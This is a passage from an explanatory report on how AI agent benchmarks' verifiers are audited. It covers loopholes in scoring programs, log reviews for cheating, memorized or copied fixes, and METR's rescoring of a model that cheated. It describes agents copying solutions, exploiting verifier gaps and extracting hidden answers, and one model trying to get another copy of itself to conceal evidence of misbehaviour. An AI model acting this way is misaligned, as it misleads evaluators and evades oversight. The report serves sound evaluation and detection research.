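An auditor can settle such predictions by submitting prepared solutions to the verifier and comparing its verdicts with the correct ones. This is a form of mutation testing, in which software engineers plant faults in a working program to see whether its test suite detects them. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) treats the correct solution as the program and the verifier as the test suite.

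The auditor must know whether each solution is right without consulting the verifier. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests verifiers written by language models, labels each solution as a pass or a fail before any verifier runs. It bases the label on the task's requirements and on the change made to the reference solution to produce the new one. The set includes the reference solution, variants that meet every requirement in a different way, ordinary errors such as half-finished work and near misses, and attacks that exploit gaps in the checks or fake the signs of success.

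### Scoring a verifier's reach

An auditor can use such solutions to measure a verifier's reach, which is the fraction of stated requirements whose violation changes the verdict from pass to fail. The auditor splits the instruction into separate requirements and, for each one, prepares a solution that breaks only that requirement. The auditor also prepares some valid alternatives to the reference solution, then runs everything through the verifier and records the verdicts.

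Suppose an agent must summarise a file of sales. The instruction has eight requirements: remove duplicate rows, leave out refunds, total the sales by month, round to two decimal places, list the months in order, write the result as JSON, save it under a given name, and leave the original file unchanged. The verifier compares the agent's summary with a correct one. It fails any solution with wrong totals, unrounded figures, months out of order, the wrong format or the wrong file name. But the sales file contains no duplicates or refunds, so a program that ignores both still produces the right summary. The verifier also does not check the original file. Five of the eight violations change the verdict, so the reach is 5/8, or 0.625.

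An auditor who only read the tests could easily miss two of the three gaps, because the tests compare whole summaries and so seem to check everything in them. Those two gaps come from the data, and running a faulty solution exposes them.

The result also depends on how the auditor breaks each requirement. Almost any check of the months' order would catch a reversed list, but a check of only the first month would miss a swap later in the list. A reach score is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the broken solutions used to compute it. The score also gives every requirement equal weight, so a rounding rule counts as much as the totals.

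"Verifier reach" is a working term. The closest published measure is requirement coverage, which Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) use in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*. In their system, language models write tasks for agents that operate desktop software, and the verifiers for those tasks. Coverage is the share of a task's requirements that the system has tied to a check it can run. A full verifier covers every requirement, while a partial one covers some and lists the rest as gaps. If the system cannot observe anything meaningful about the outcome, it marks the task as blocked and no agent attempts it.

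Coverage was 92.5% across 962 tasks, which shows that checks exist but not that each would catch a violation. In the sales example, the comparison of summaries arguably covers seven of the eight requirements, for a coverage of 0.875 against a reach of 0.625. Wang, Tong and colleagues tested their verifiers on some outcomes that should fail, which is closer to measuring reach. They also compared the verifiers' verdicts with human judgments of 400 runs by one agent, and the two agreed on 84.0%. Some disagreements came from partial coverage, and others arose because the verifier lacked information about the software's state or read it from the wrong field.

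### Averages and complete verifiers

A benchmark's mean reach does not show how many of its verifiers are complete. The mean is 0.9 if 90 of 100 tasks have a reach of 1 and the other ten have a reach of 0, and it is also 0.9 if every verifier misses one requirement in ten. Discarding ten tasks would fix the first benchmark, but the second would need a repair to every task.

*Veritas* reports results that can illustrate the difference for τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Its near misses omit one step of the reference solution or change one value slightly, such as an amount that is off by one. Of the 146 tasks, 89 had verifiers that caught every near miss. Another 33 had verifiers that rejected an agent that did nothing, but accepted at least one near miss; these caught an average of 53% of a task's near misses. In the remaining 24 tasks, the right outcome leaves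 the database unchanged, so doing nothing passes the database check, the weakness Zhu and colleagues found in the original benchmark. If the verifiers for those 24 tasks count as catching nothing, verifiers caught about 73% of near misses in the average task, but only 61% of the tasks had a verifier that caught them all. These figures are only analogous to reach, because the near misses come from steps in the reference solution, not from requirements in the instruction.

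Reach also does not measure false rejection. A verifier that accepted only an exact copy of the reference solution would have a reach of 1, because it would reject every violation along with every valid alternative. An auditor therefore has to report separately the share of valid alternatives that the verifier rejects.

SWE-bench Verified shows why both figures matter. The *Veritas* audit took 140 of its tasks and, where possible, deleted one added line from the developers' repair. Two tasks gave unstable results, but on the other 138 the tests rejected every damaged repair and every empty one. Aggarwal and Hu's inspection nevertheless implied that more than a fifth of the benchmark's tasks have tests that are too strict. The audit could not detect these false rejections because it submitted no valid alternative repairs on SWE-bench Verified. It could also have missed false acceptances, since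 agents make mistakes that deleting a line doesn't imitate. *Veritas* cites an earlier study, *UTBoost* (2025), which found that the tests for 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks accepted wrong repairs.

### The Veritas audit

*Veritas* is mainly about a system that generates verifiers. Its developers judged these verifiers by how often they agreed with the official ones, so they first had to find out which official verdicts they could trust. To do this, they audited six benchmarks, and their results include the following counts.

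| Benchmark | Tasks with a confirmed defect | How the auditors made wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 (33%) | A language model read the verifier's code and wrote counterexamples |
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 (34%) | They removed one block of changes from the reference repair |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 66 (9%) | They cut the reference solution short or corrupted its output |
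| TB-Science | 3 of 70 (4%) | They cut the reference solution short or corrupted its output |

The percentages do not rank the benchmarks, because the searches differed in how thorough they were and in what they counted as a defect.

Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks include survival analysis and option pricing, has a separate scoring program for each task. A language model read about 43,000 lines of these programs and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each one, with any doubt counting as a refutation, which left 158. The auditors then wrote solutions to exploit 70 of these and ran them against the real scoring programs. They confirmed 36 defects and refuted 2. One solution failed to run, and the other 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks on the auditors' computers.

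The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 tasks. Including defects that survived the second model's objections but weren't confirmed by execution would raise the total to 62 tasks. Since 36 of the 38 conclusive tests confirmed the defect, many of the unconfirmed defects are probably real too, and 27 is more likely to be too low than too high.

Some of the confirmed gaps are large. In a task about transferring customer data, the scoring program compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. A solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. In a survival-analysis task, the program searches the agent's script for five text patterns but never runs it, and it accepts results in which random numbers replace the survival times. Scoring programs also reject correct answers. One gives zero to the standard syntax of SLURM, software that schedules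 jobs on computing clusters.

The DeepSWE count is harder to interpret. *Veritas* describes this benchmark's verifiers as the strongest it examined, because their authors wrote them by hand to accept any working implementation. But on 36 of 106 tasks, the verifier gave full marks to a repair with a whole block of changes missing. The audit defines any such repair as incomplete. However, developers sometimes tidy up code or add explanations while fixing a bug, and a repair without those changes may still do everything the instruction asks. When the auditors removed single lines instead, repairs on 50 tasks still passed, but on at least 18 of those tasks the missing line was only a comment or documentation, so they left the single-line figure out of their summary. The figure for blocks may also include a few harmless removals.

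The auditors altered reference solutions from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science, a related benchmark of scientific research workflows, and checked by hand whether the ones the official tests accepted were actually wrong. They ran each solution without its last effective line or its final quarter, or changed its output files, for example by increasing a number by 10%, deleting a record or emptying the file. On Terminal-Bench, the tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Of these, 34 still met every requirement, often because the missing line only printed a message, and 10 were wrong. Assuming that the 89 rejected solutions were all wrong too, the tests accepted about 10% of the defective solutions. Counting all 44 as false acceptances would have given a rate of 33%. For TB-Science, the corrected rate is about 5%.

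The counts of defective tasks for these two benchmarks are also low partly because many setups failed. The auditors could test only 33 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 of the 70 TB-Science tasks. For the rest, the environment did not build or the reference solution did not pass on their computers. Among the tasks they could test, the defect rates are 18% and 8%, double the shares in the table. The alterations were also generic. The solutions for Agents' Last Exam targeted gaps in each verifier's code, and a similarly targeted search here would probably find more defects.

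*Veritas* concludes that official verifiers are more often too lenient than too strict. The evidence from Agents' Last Exam supports this. The auditing model looked for both kinds of error there, and of the 158 surviving defects, 91 made the scoring too lenient and 29 made it too strict. On DeepSWE and the two terminal benchmarks, however, the auditors submitted damaged solutions but no valid solutions chosen to be different, so they would have found little excessive strictness even if it were common.

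Verifiers written by language models seem to err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers that Veritas generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In one case, the task did not give the exact answer, and verifiers from other systems tested for a wrong guess and rejected the correct answer. Replacing official tests with generated ones could therefore reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

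### Side effects and leftover code

A list of requirements leaves out what people take for granted. For example, someone who asks for an invoice to be sent does not usually add that it should be sent only once. Computer scientists call the requested result a postcondition, and the rule that everything else should stay the same a frame condition. A verifier can check every stated requirement and still fail to enforce the frame condition.

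Abrich tested this on AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena, in which they use business software through a web browser. He edited the reference solution by hand to omit or change some of the requested work, or to add a change that nobody had requested. A separate check of the saved data then showed whether the edit had taken effect. This check was needed because repeating an action sometimes has no effect, and the verifier is then right to accept the run.

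In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the tests still passed. The tests match each new request to a coworker who owes money, but they treat a second request to the same person as the same match and do not count the requests.

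Abrich tried the same edit on 48 AppWorld tasks, made from 16 templates with three variants each. The tests accepted 39 of the edited runs, but in 33 of them the repetition had added nothing that the data check counted. The other six were confirmed false acceptances, and they came from just two templates, the payment task and one about adding songs to a queue. Abrich notes that variants of a template nearly always get the same verdict, so the six cases are better evidence of two faults than of six. By contrast, the tests rejected all 168 runs in which he had left out or changed some of the requested work.

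WorkArena uses a script in the web page to set a flag if the agent alters a field outside the task, and its verifier fails the run if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, it accepted all 36 runs in which an unrequested field had been filled in. He had planned 84 such comparisons, but technical problems left 48 unresolved, so the result covers only 12 fields on two forms.

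When called after every entry, the verifier caught any extra field that the agent filled in first and any extra choice from a drop-down menu, but it still passed all eight runs in which the last entry was in a text box or a link to another record. According to Abrich, the browser reports a change to such a field only when the user moves on, so if the user's next click submits the form, the flag appears and disappears before the verifier can read it. A copy of the verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with extra entries and accepted all 12 correct ones.

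Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so his counts show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make errors that the verifiers miss. He also has a commercial interest in the problem, since he runs a company whose software checks whether automated actions had their intended effect. But his evidence is public, and he cites a concurrent study by Sun (2026) with similar findings. Sun planted 110 harmful changes in the final states of tasks from three benchmarks. The official verifiers caught 100, and all ten they missed were side effects.

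Verifiers can also fail to measure the quality of the code an agent leaves behind. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) studied agents that write small programs, or tools, to solve one task and can reuse them in later ones. The verifier scored only the answers. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then ran 222 of these tools on new inputs of the kind they were meant to handle, with five or six inputs for each capability. 215 of the tools (96.8%) scored zero, although the agents had passed roughly a third of the tasks in the same runs. Handwritten tools got every answer right, so the new inputs were solvable.

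This was a small pilot with one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The 96.8% also includes tools from tasks that the agents failed, so it is not the rate of broken tools behind accepted answers. The study does identify a requirement that matters in engineering and that checking one answer cannot test: the code should work on inputs other than the one the agent was given.

### Rubrics and model judges

Much research work has no single correct output, so PaperBench and some other benchmarks have a language model mark each criterion in a rubric as met or unmet. To test such a verifier, an auditor needs human verdicts on the same criteria.

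Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, collected 2,464 verdicts on agents' work on 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers judged each criterion independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected errors. The researchers compared four verifiers, including their own, Gandalf, against these final verdicts. They then repeated the comparison on 396 criteria from personal-productivity tasks, such as managing schedules and contacting people.

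| Verifier | What it examines | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The agent's files and tools, in the agent's environment | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the files the agent changed | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | The record of the agent's actions | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

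The bankers disagreed with each other on 7.9% of the criteria, which is close to the best verifiers' error rates on these tasks. The ranking also depends on the type of work. Archipelago came close to Gandalf on banking tasks, where the evidence is mostly in documents, but did much worse on tasks that often required checking whether the agent had sent a message or created an appointment. A verifier cannot reliably judge a requirement if what it reads doesn't include the evidence.

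On banking tasks, all four verifiers made more mistakes on criteria that required tracing a value from one part of the work to another (14% to 29%) than on criteria about whether a figure matched its source (5% to 12%). Checking a replicated experiment may involve similar tracing, from a reported result back to the code that produced it. The banking error rates should not be applied directly to research rubrics, but they are a reason to report a judge's accuracy by type of criterion as well as on average.

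Gandalf's accuracy also depended on which language model it used. Dücker and colleagues summarise accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of unmet criteria that the verifier finds with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are right. Gandalf's F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 across eight models. Extra guidance about banking conventions made no measurable difference to F1, but it made Gandalf mark criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. On an unweighted rubric, the added guidance would therefore have lowered the same work's score by about two points.

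The banking rubrics had a median of 104 criteria, so a 9% error rate means nine or ten wrong verdicts on a typical task. If false "met" and false "unmet" verdicts are equally common, they mostly cancel out in the total. These errors would matter much more on a benchmark that required an agent to meet every criterion. Handshake AI Research, which published the study, also developed Gandalf. The banking data include only one attempt at each task. The researchers released the data and code, so anyone can rerun the banking comparison.

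Even without human verdicts, an auditor can check whether a judge is consistent. *Veritas* did this for MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a list of factual claims. Across 500 tasks, the judge changed its verdict on 72 when it graded the same text twice, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. It rejected correct paraphrases of the reference answer on 47 tasks. On 25 tasks it did not fully accept the reference claims even when they appeared word for word, so paraphrasing probably did not cause all 47 rejections. The judge was also told to allow numerical errors of up to 5%, but it rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40.

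### From verifier errors to a pass rate

With true success *s*, false rejection *r* and false acceptance *a*, the observed pass rate is again

*q* = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

Suppose an agent really succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, and the verifier rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 20% of incorrect work. Then 45 successes and 10 failures pass, so *q* is 0.55. The score is only five percentage points too high, but 10 of the 55 passes, or 18%, are for incorrect work.

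If an auditor knows the two error rates, the formula can be turned around to estimate true success:

*s* = (*q* − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*).

The estimate is sensitive to errors in those rates. With an observed pass rate of 55% and a false-rejection rate of 10%, the true success rate is 56% if the verifier accepts 10% of incorrect work, but 42% if it accepts 30%.

The rate *r* is also easy to confuse with the share of failing verdicts that are wrong. Dong and colleagues (2026), cited by Abrich, found that 15.3% of 150 failing verdicts on five computer-use benchmarks were mistaken. This share depends on how often the agents succeed. In the example above, the verifier fails 45 attempts, of which 5 (11%) are correct. If 90 of the agent's 100 attempts were correct, the same verifier would fail 9 correct attempts and 8 incorrect ones, so more than half of its failing verdicts would be wrong. A high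 share of mistaken failing verdicts may therefore reflect a strong agent as much as a bad verifier.

Reach cannot substitute for the missing error rate, because agents do not break every requirement equally often. A verifier with a reach of 0.625 therefore does not necessarily accept 37.5% of incorrect work. In the sales example, a model that tends to forget about rounding would almost always fail, while a model that tends to overwrite the original file would pass every time. The verifier's false-acceptance rate would be near 0 for the first model and near 1 for the second.

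Verifiers may also accept wrong solutions more often as models improve. Weak agents often produce nothing usable, which verifiers are good at catching. On all 72 terminal tasks that the *Veritas* auditors could check, the tests rejected an agent that did nothing. The wrong solutions that passed were mostly complete, and a stronger agent probably fails in this way more often. In an extreme case, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, whose work Abrich cites, achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the tasks.

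False rejection can also depend on the model. In tasks like the pylint one, a model that saw the original repair in training may use the function name the test requires, while a model that wrote an equally good repair from scratch would fail for using a different name.

These differences can put two models in the wrong order. Suppose the verifier rejects 10% of correct work from both. A model that solves 50% of the tasks scores 55% if the verifier accepts 20% of its incorrect work. A model that solves 45% scores 57% if its errors are harder to detect and the verifier accepts 30% of its incorrect work.

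Old AppWorld runs give some idea of how such habits vary. Among 249 runs that sent a payment request, Abrich found 29 in which the agent made the same request twice, spread across 11 of the 14 combinations of agent and model. All 29 runs failed, some because their tasks had a test that counted requests, so the repeated requests never led to an undeserved pass. On tasks without such a test, repeating requests could have raised some models' scores and not others'.

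Prepared solutions can show that a verifier has a gap, but they do not have the same mix of errors as any particular model's work. To estimate *a* for a model, an auditor has to sample that model's own attempts and judge which ones really succeeded.

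## What records of agents' runs reveal

A run record, or log, shows how an agent arrived at the work it submitted. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete log as covering what the agent received, what it did, and how the verifier judged the result. The record of what the agent did includes every command and error message, along with any reasoning the model wrote down.

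An agent that fixes a bug and passes every test may have worked out the fault from the code, copied the developers' fix from somewhere in the environment, or reproduced that fix from its training data. The submitted code could be identical in each case. Auditors who find a shortcut in the task's files can use the log of a run to check whether the agent took it.

Logs also reveal failures that have little to do with skill. Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier work in which mistakes in using tools accounted for at least half of failed tasks. In their own study of τ-bench's airline tasks, they found that task errors and ambiguities had understated the performance of leading agents by nearly 50% on a measure that requires an agent to pass all five attempts at a task.

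### From a flag to a new score

In a typical log audit, software flags suspicious runs, a person or a second model confirms or rejects the flags, and the auditor changes the scores. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes two versions of this process. For FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, a rule-based scanner searches each log. An attempt scores zero if the scanner finds clear evidence, such as a download of the project's own solution. If the evidence is weaker, such as a download from a copy of the project, a language model judges the attempt if it passed. For Terminal-Bench, a language model reads the full log of every passing attempt alongside the task, its tests and its reference solution.

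The model needs a definition of cheating, since agents often have good reasons to use the internet. Artificial Analysis lets agents install software and read documentation. An agent may even search for the solution, as long as it doesn't find one and then works out the answer itself. But an agent that finds the solution scores zero, even if it rewrites the answer in its own words.

The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counted an exploit attempt whenever an agent carried out an action whose commands made its purpose clear, even if the agent later undid the action or the environment blocked it. Language models read every run, and people checked each counted finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. The researchers listed eleven borderline cases separately. Artificial Analysis counts only attempts that would otherwise have passed, which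 suits its purpose of correcting a score. Its rate is therefore not comparable with *OWE-Bench*'s, which better reflects how often agents try to cheat.

Suspicious behaviour needs confirmation because it often has no effect on the result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports an automated review of runs by the model Qwen-Turbo on software tasks used for training. In 21% of the runs, the agent searched the project's history, where a fix might be found. These runs succeeded 57% of the time, slightly less than the baseline of about 60%. This may be because the researchers had already removed some known leaks, or because agents also search the history when they are stuck or trying to understand the code. The 4% of runs in which the agent retrieved solution material succeeded 72% of the time.

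People can also make mistakes when flagging runs. Terminal-Bench lets developers challenge flags on runs they submit to its leaderboard, and it plans to publish its judge so that developers can check their runs before submitting them.

### Copied fixes

Software projects keep a history of every change. A SWE-bench task resets a project to its state just before a fix, but if the environment still contains the later history, it also contains the fix. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original setup for that benchmark left the full history visible to the agent.

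A review by the company Datacurve, reported by VentureBeat, found that agents passed some runs because they had read the answer there. Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in the finding. Artificial Analysis also cited such copying when it replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026.

Replacing SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE moved Codex with GPT-5.5 ahead of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Opus 4.8, by 76 points to 73, according to The Decoder. This change doesn't show how much copying had affected the earlier scores, because DeepSWE has different tasks and OpenAI found that many of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were faulty for other reasons. Rescoring the old runs and counting copied solutions as failures would have isolated the effect of copying.

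The problem affects more than one benchmark. *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of training methods for agents, found copied fixes in runs on SWE-bench Verified and in its own training runs. In other environments, agents recovered the missing code from leftover copies of the project. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models, found that agents could copy from project histories or the web on all four agent benchmarks it used. The models' developers removed the histories, then checked their own runs with a language model and by hand, and found no significant cheating.

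The Center for AI Safety also blocked access to the website that hosts the projects, but warns that its fixes may be incomplete. According to Terminal-Bench, the most common loophole on its leaderboard is finding solutions online, which is hard to prevent when a benchmark is public and its tasks allow internet access.

### Remembered fixes

A model can reproduce a fix it saw during training without looking it up. OpenAI first suspected that this was happening when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One Django task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, which matches the project's release notes.

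OpenAI then tested three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each benchmark task, GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns trying different prompts to draw out details of the task from each model. GPT-5 had the task's description, fix and tests, so its prompts could have revealed the answer. Another model checked for this in the cases that looked like strong evidence that a model had memorized the task, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

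All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes, but some examples are stronger evidence of prior exposure than others. Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned the exact change to a rule for usernames, including the line numbers, which is very hard to explain without prior exposure. GPT-5.2 received part of a description saying that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the developers' two-line fix, but a good programmer might guess much of that fix from the description. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word, but the fix had deleted that comment, so Claude could have learned it from an older copy of the project without seeing the fix.

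OpenAI's examples show that contamination exists in models from three developers, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce. It says it has evidence that models are more likely to succeed if they saw the problems in training, but it does not estimate the effect on scores. In the same tests on SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

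### Measuring contamination on a leaderboard

Estimating the size of the effect requires comparison with similar tasks outside the benchmark. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, attempted this after a broader audit of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents run on several benchmarks.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the leaderboard's developers used language models to search its logs and found that an agent supplied with τ-bench had actual benchmark tasks among its built-in examples. They discovered this only after they had finished evaluating the agent, and they dropped the agent from their analysis.

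For each of nine combinations of benchmark and agent, Yang and colleagues asked whether solutions could have reached the model through its training data, searches during the run, or the software that runs and scores the agent. They rated each route as open, partly open, closed or unknown, and chose "closed" only when complete evidence showed that the route was blocked.

None of the 27 ratings was "closed", but Yang and colleagues confirmed leaks in only four of the nine combinations, all through the software. This difference is partly due to the rating rule, because it is very difficult to prove that a public benchmark is absent from a model's training data. Missing logs also left several questions unresolved. Even with the evidence available, the two raters initially agreed on whether and how a leak had occurred in only four of the nine combinations, and they settled the rest by discussion.

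Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash a project's name and a bug report, but no access to the code. Each model had to name up to three files that the developers had changed to fix the bug. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues found that models were much better at this task on SWE-bench Verified than on other projects. That gap could reflect memorization or differences between the projects.

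Yang and colleagues therefore paired each of 199 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a bug fix that was from the same project but not in SWE-bench. They chose fixes similar to the tasks in date, report length and size of change, without seeing any model's answers. They then removed 98 pairs in which at least one report named a file that the fix had changed, and one pair in which both reports were about the same bug.

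On the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −3 to +23 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and from −7 to +21 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results are compatible with either no effect or a large one. With the same variability, it would take about 170 pairs for the interval around a ten-point gap to exclude zero.

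Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret. OpenAI's reviewers chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly because their descriptions were clear, and clear descriptions may make the right files easier to guess. The matched fixes were public, so the models may have memorised those too, which would hide some of the effect.

A second test asked the models to reconstruct the code of the fix. An automatic scorer searched for exact copies of distinctive lines and flagged 3 of 168 answers. Human reviewers judged two of the three to be false alarms. In the sample they read, the reviewers found five answers that did reproduce part of the fix, four of which the scorer had missed. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about how common such reproduction is. A study that relied on the scorer alone might have reported that models hardly ever reproduce fixes.

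### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

After an auditor confirms that an agent cheated, someone must still decide how to score the attempt. METR (June 2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, showed how much can depend on this decision. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured in hours of work by a skilled person.

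METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
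|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would not have solved the tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours is too low if it could have solved some of them. Counting them as successes treats cheating as the skill under test. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks in its set take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

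METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The choice of rule usually matters less when cheating is rare. In 4.3% of the Qwen-Turbo runs, the agent retrieved solution material. Scoring all of these runs as zero would lower the overall success rate by about 3.1 percentage points. But if they would otherwise have succeeded at the baseline rate, the retrieved solutions added only about half a point.

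### Tracing research results to experiments

When a benchmark task is to reproduce research, the expected answer is usually printed in the paper. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the expected answer to one benchmark task is an image-classification accuracy of 79.42%. An agent could report that figure without running anything, and a verifier that only compared numbers would accept it.

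RECLAIM consists of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the agent has to reproduce one result to within a set margin, using a fixed computing budget. Claude Sonnet 5 then audits the log and saved files, treating the agent's report as unproven. It traces each number to the run that produced it and checks that the run used the right data and settings. If the evidence is unclear, it can recalculate the result from the saved outputs, but it does not repeat the experiment. A number copied from the paper or typed directly into the code reduces the score to zero.

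Four agents attempted each paper once, and the auditor confirmed 73 of the 400 attempts, or 18%. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that had released code, data and a trained model. The best rate fell to 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% where it also had to write the code. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to implement the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

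Human graders independently scored nearly all the attempts, and they agreed with the auditor about which papers the agents had reproduced with an F1 of 0.82. If the graders confirmed about as many attempts as the auditor did, they would have disputed roughly 13 of the 73 it confirmed. Some of those disagreements may be grader errors, because only one person graded each attempt.

Copying a number is easier to detect than selecting one, because a copied number has no experiment behind it. A selected number comes from a real run that the agent chose for its result. If a single run has a 30% chance of landing within the accepted range, at least one of five runs will do so 83% of the time. To detect selection, an auditor has to see all five runs and the order in which they happened.

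In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) check for both problems. They used 1,029 published results from 36 papers. Five people had each reproduced every result, and the spread of their five attempts set its accepted range. When an agent's number falls within the range, an auditing model examines the code, logs and timestamps for signs that the agent copied the number, altered it, chose it after seeing the outcome, or measured something else. A second model tries to refute each accusation, and the agent's result is rejected only if the evidence survives.

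In one round of tests, four models working from the researchers' original code produced 3,473 numbers within the accepted ranges. The main auditor, Codex, rejected 330 of them, or 9.5%. Without the audit, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate would have been 84% instead of 68%, and Opus 5's would have been 93% instead of 89%. A verifier that compared only the numbers would therefore have reduced the gap between the two models from 21 points to 9.

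The study mainly tested whether better documentation helps agents reproduce research. When the models received repaired code and a detailed guide, Codex rejected only 39 of 3,859 matching numbers. This suggests that many invalid results came from unclear or broken procedures, which the agents had replaced with something easier.

The audits missed some cases. Two people reviewed 818 results from eight of the papers and found 39 invalid ones. Codex had caught 31 of these, and Claude, the alternative auditor, caught 24. Each wrongly rejected only four of the 779 valid results. In one audited case, an agent measured a training time of 32.5 seconds but reported an estimate of 206 seconds for the full dataset. The measured times also fell within the accepted ranges, so an auditor could detect the substitution only from the run record.

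### Shortcuts that leave little or no trace

A single bad step can be hard to find in a long log. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents HackBench, a set of 169 logs of automated research that contain cheating. The median log has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which only one is part of the cheating. The researchers inserted the cheating into 128 of the logs because agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it. A detector that does well on HackBench may therefore miss cheating that agents come up with on their own.

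An auditor also depends on what the harness records and on what the model writes down. *OWE-Bench* never requires written reasoning as proof of cheating, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal. A model may also hide what it is doing. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if future models show less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

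Recall from training is even harder to detect, because a model can remember a fix without running a command. GPT-5.2 mentioned Django's version history in its reasoning, but it could have written the same code without doing so. A log with no sign of copying can therefore rule out only the kinds of copying that the harness would have recorded. In response, OpenAI is investing in privately written tasks, whose solutions are less likely to be in the training data.

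## Repairing tasks and scoring the agents again

Researchers can measure how much defective tasks distort a benchmark's scores by comparing the same agents' scores before and after the tasks are repaired. Buchanan and colleagues did this with Terminal-Bench 2.0. The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, came out in May 2026.

Version 2.0 is an informative case because its developers had already checked it with unusual care. Jonathan Gabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that each task received an average of three hours of human review. The developers also had an agent try to cheat on every task to expose loopholes. Even so, within months the project had more than 50 open reports of defective tasks.

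### From a complaint to a repair

A complaint shows that something went wrong but may not identify the cause. Buchanan and colleagues found that some of the repairs users suggested treated only the symptom, for instance by loosening a text pattern in a test, so they ran a series of checks on each task.

One agent gathers evidence from the task's files, the records of earlier runs, and users' reports, without judging it. A second agent, the auditor, compares this evidence with a fixed list of criteria. It assigns a main defect label or "no defect found", locates any fault, and proposes a repair. A third agent challenges the label, looks for missing evidence, and assesses whether the repair would fix the underlying fault. It also rebuilds the environment and reruns the reference solution.

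The researchers added this last stage, which reruns the reference solutions, because the auditor alone did not reliably detect drift in outside software or websites. If a reference solution passed at release and fails now, something has changed. The rerun can miss drift that affects only other solutions, such as a change to a package that the reference solution doesn't use.

The agents can propose repairs but cannot make them. A maintainer reads each proposal and decides whether to accept it.

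### Defects in 28 of 89 tasks

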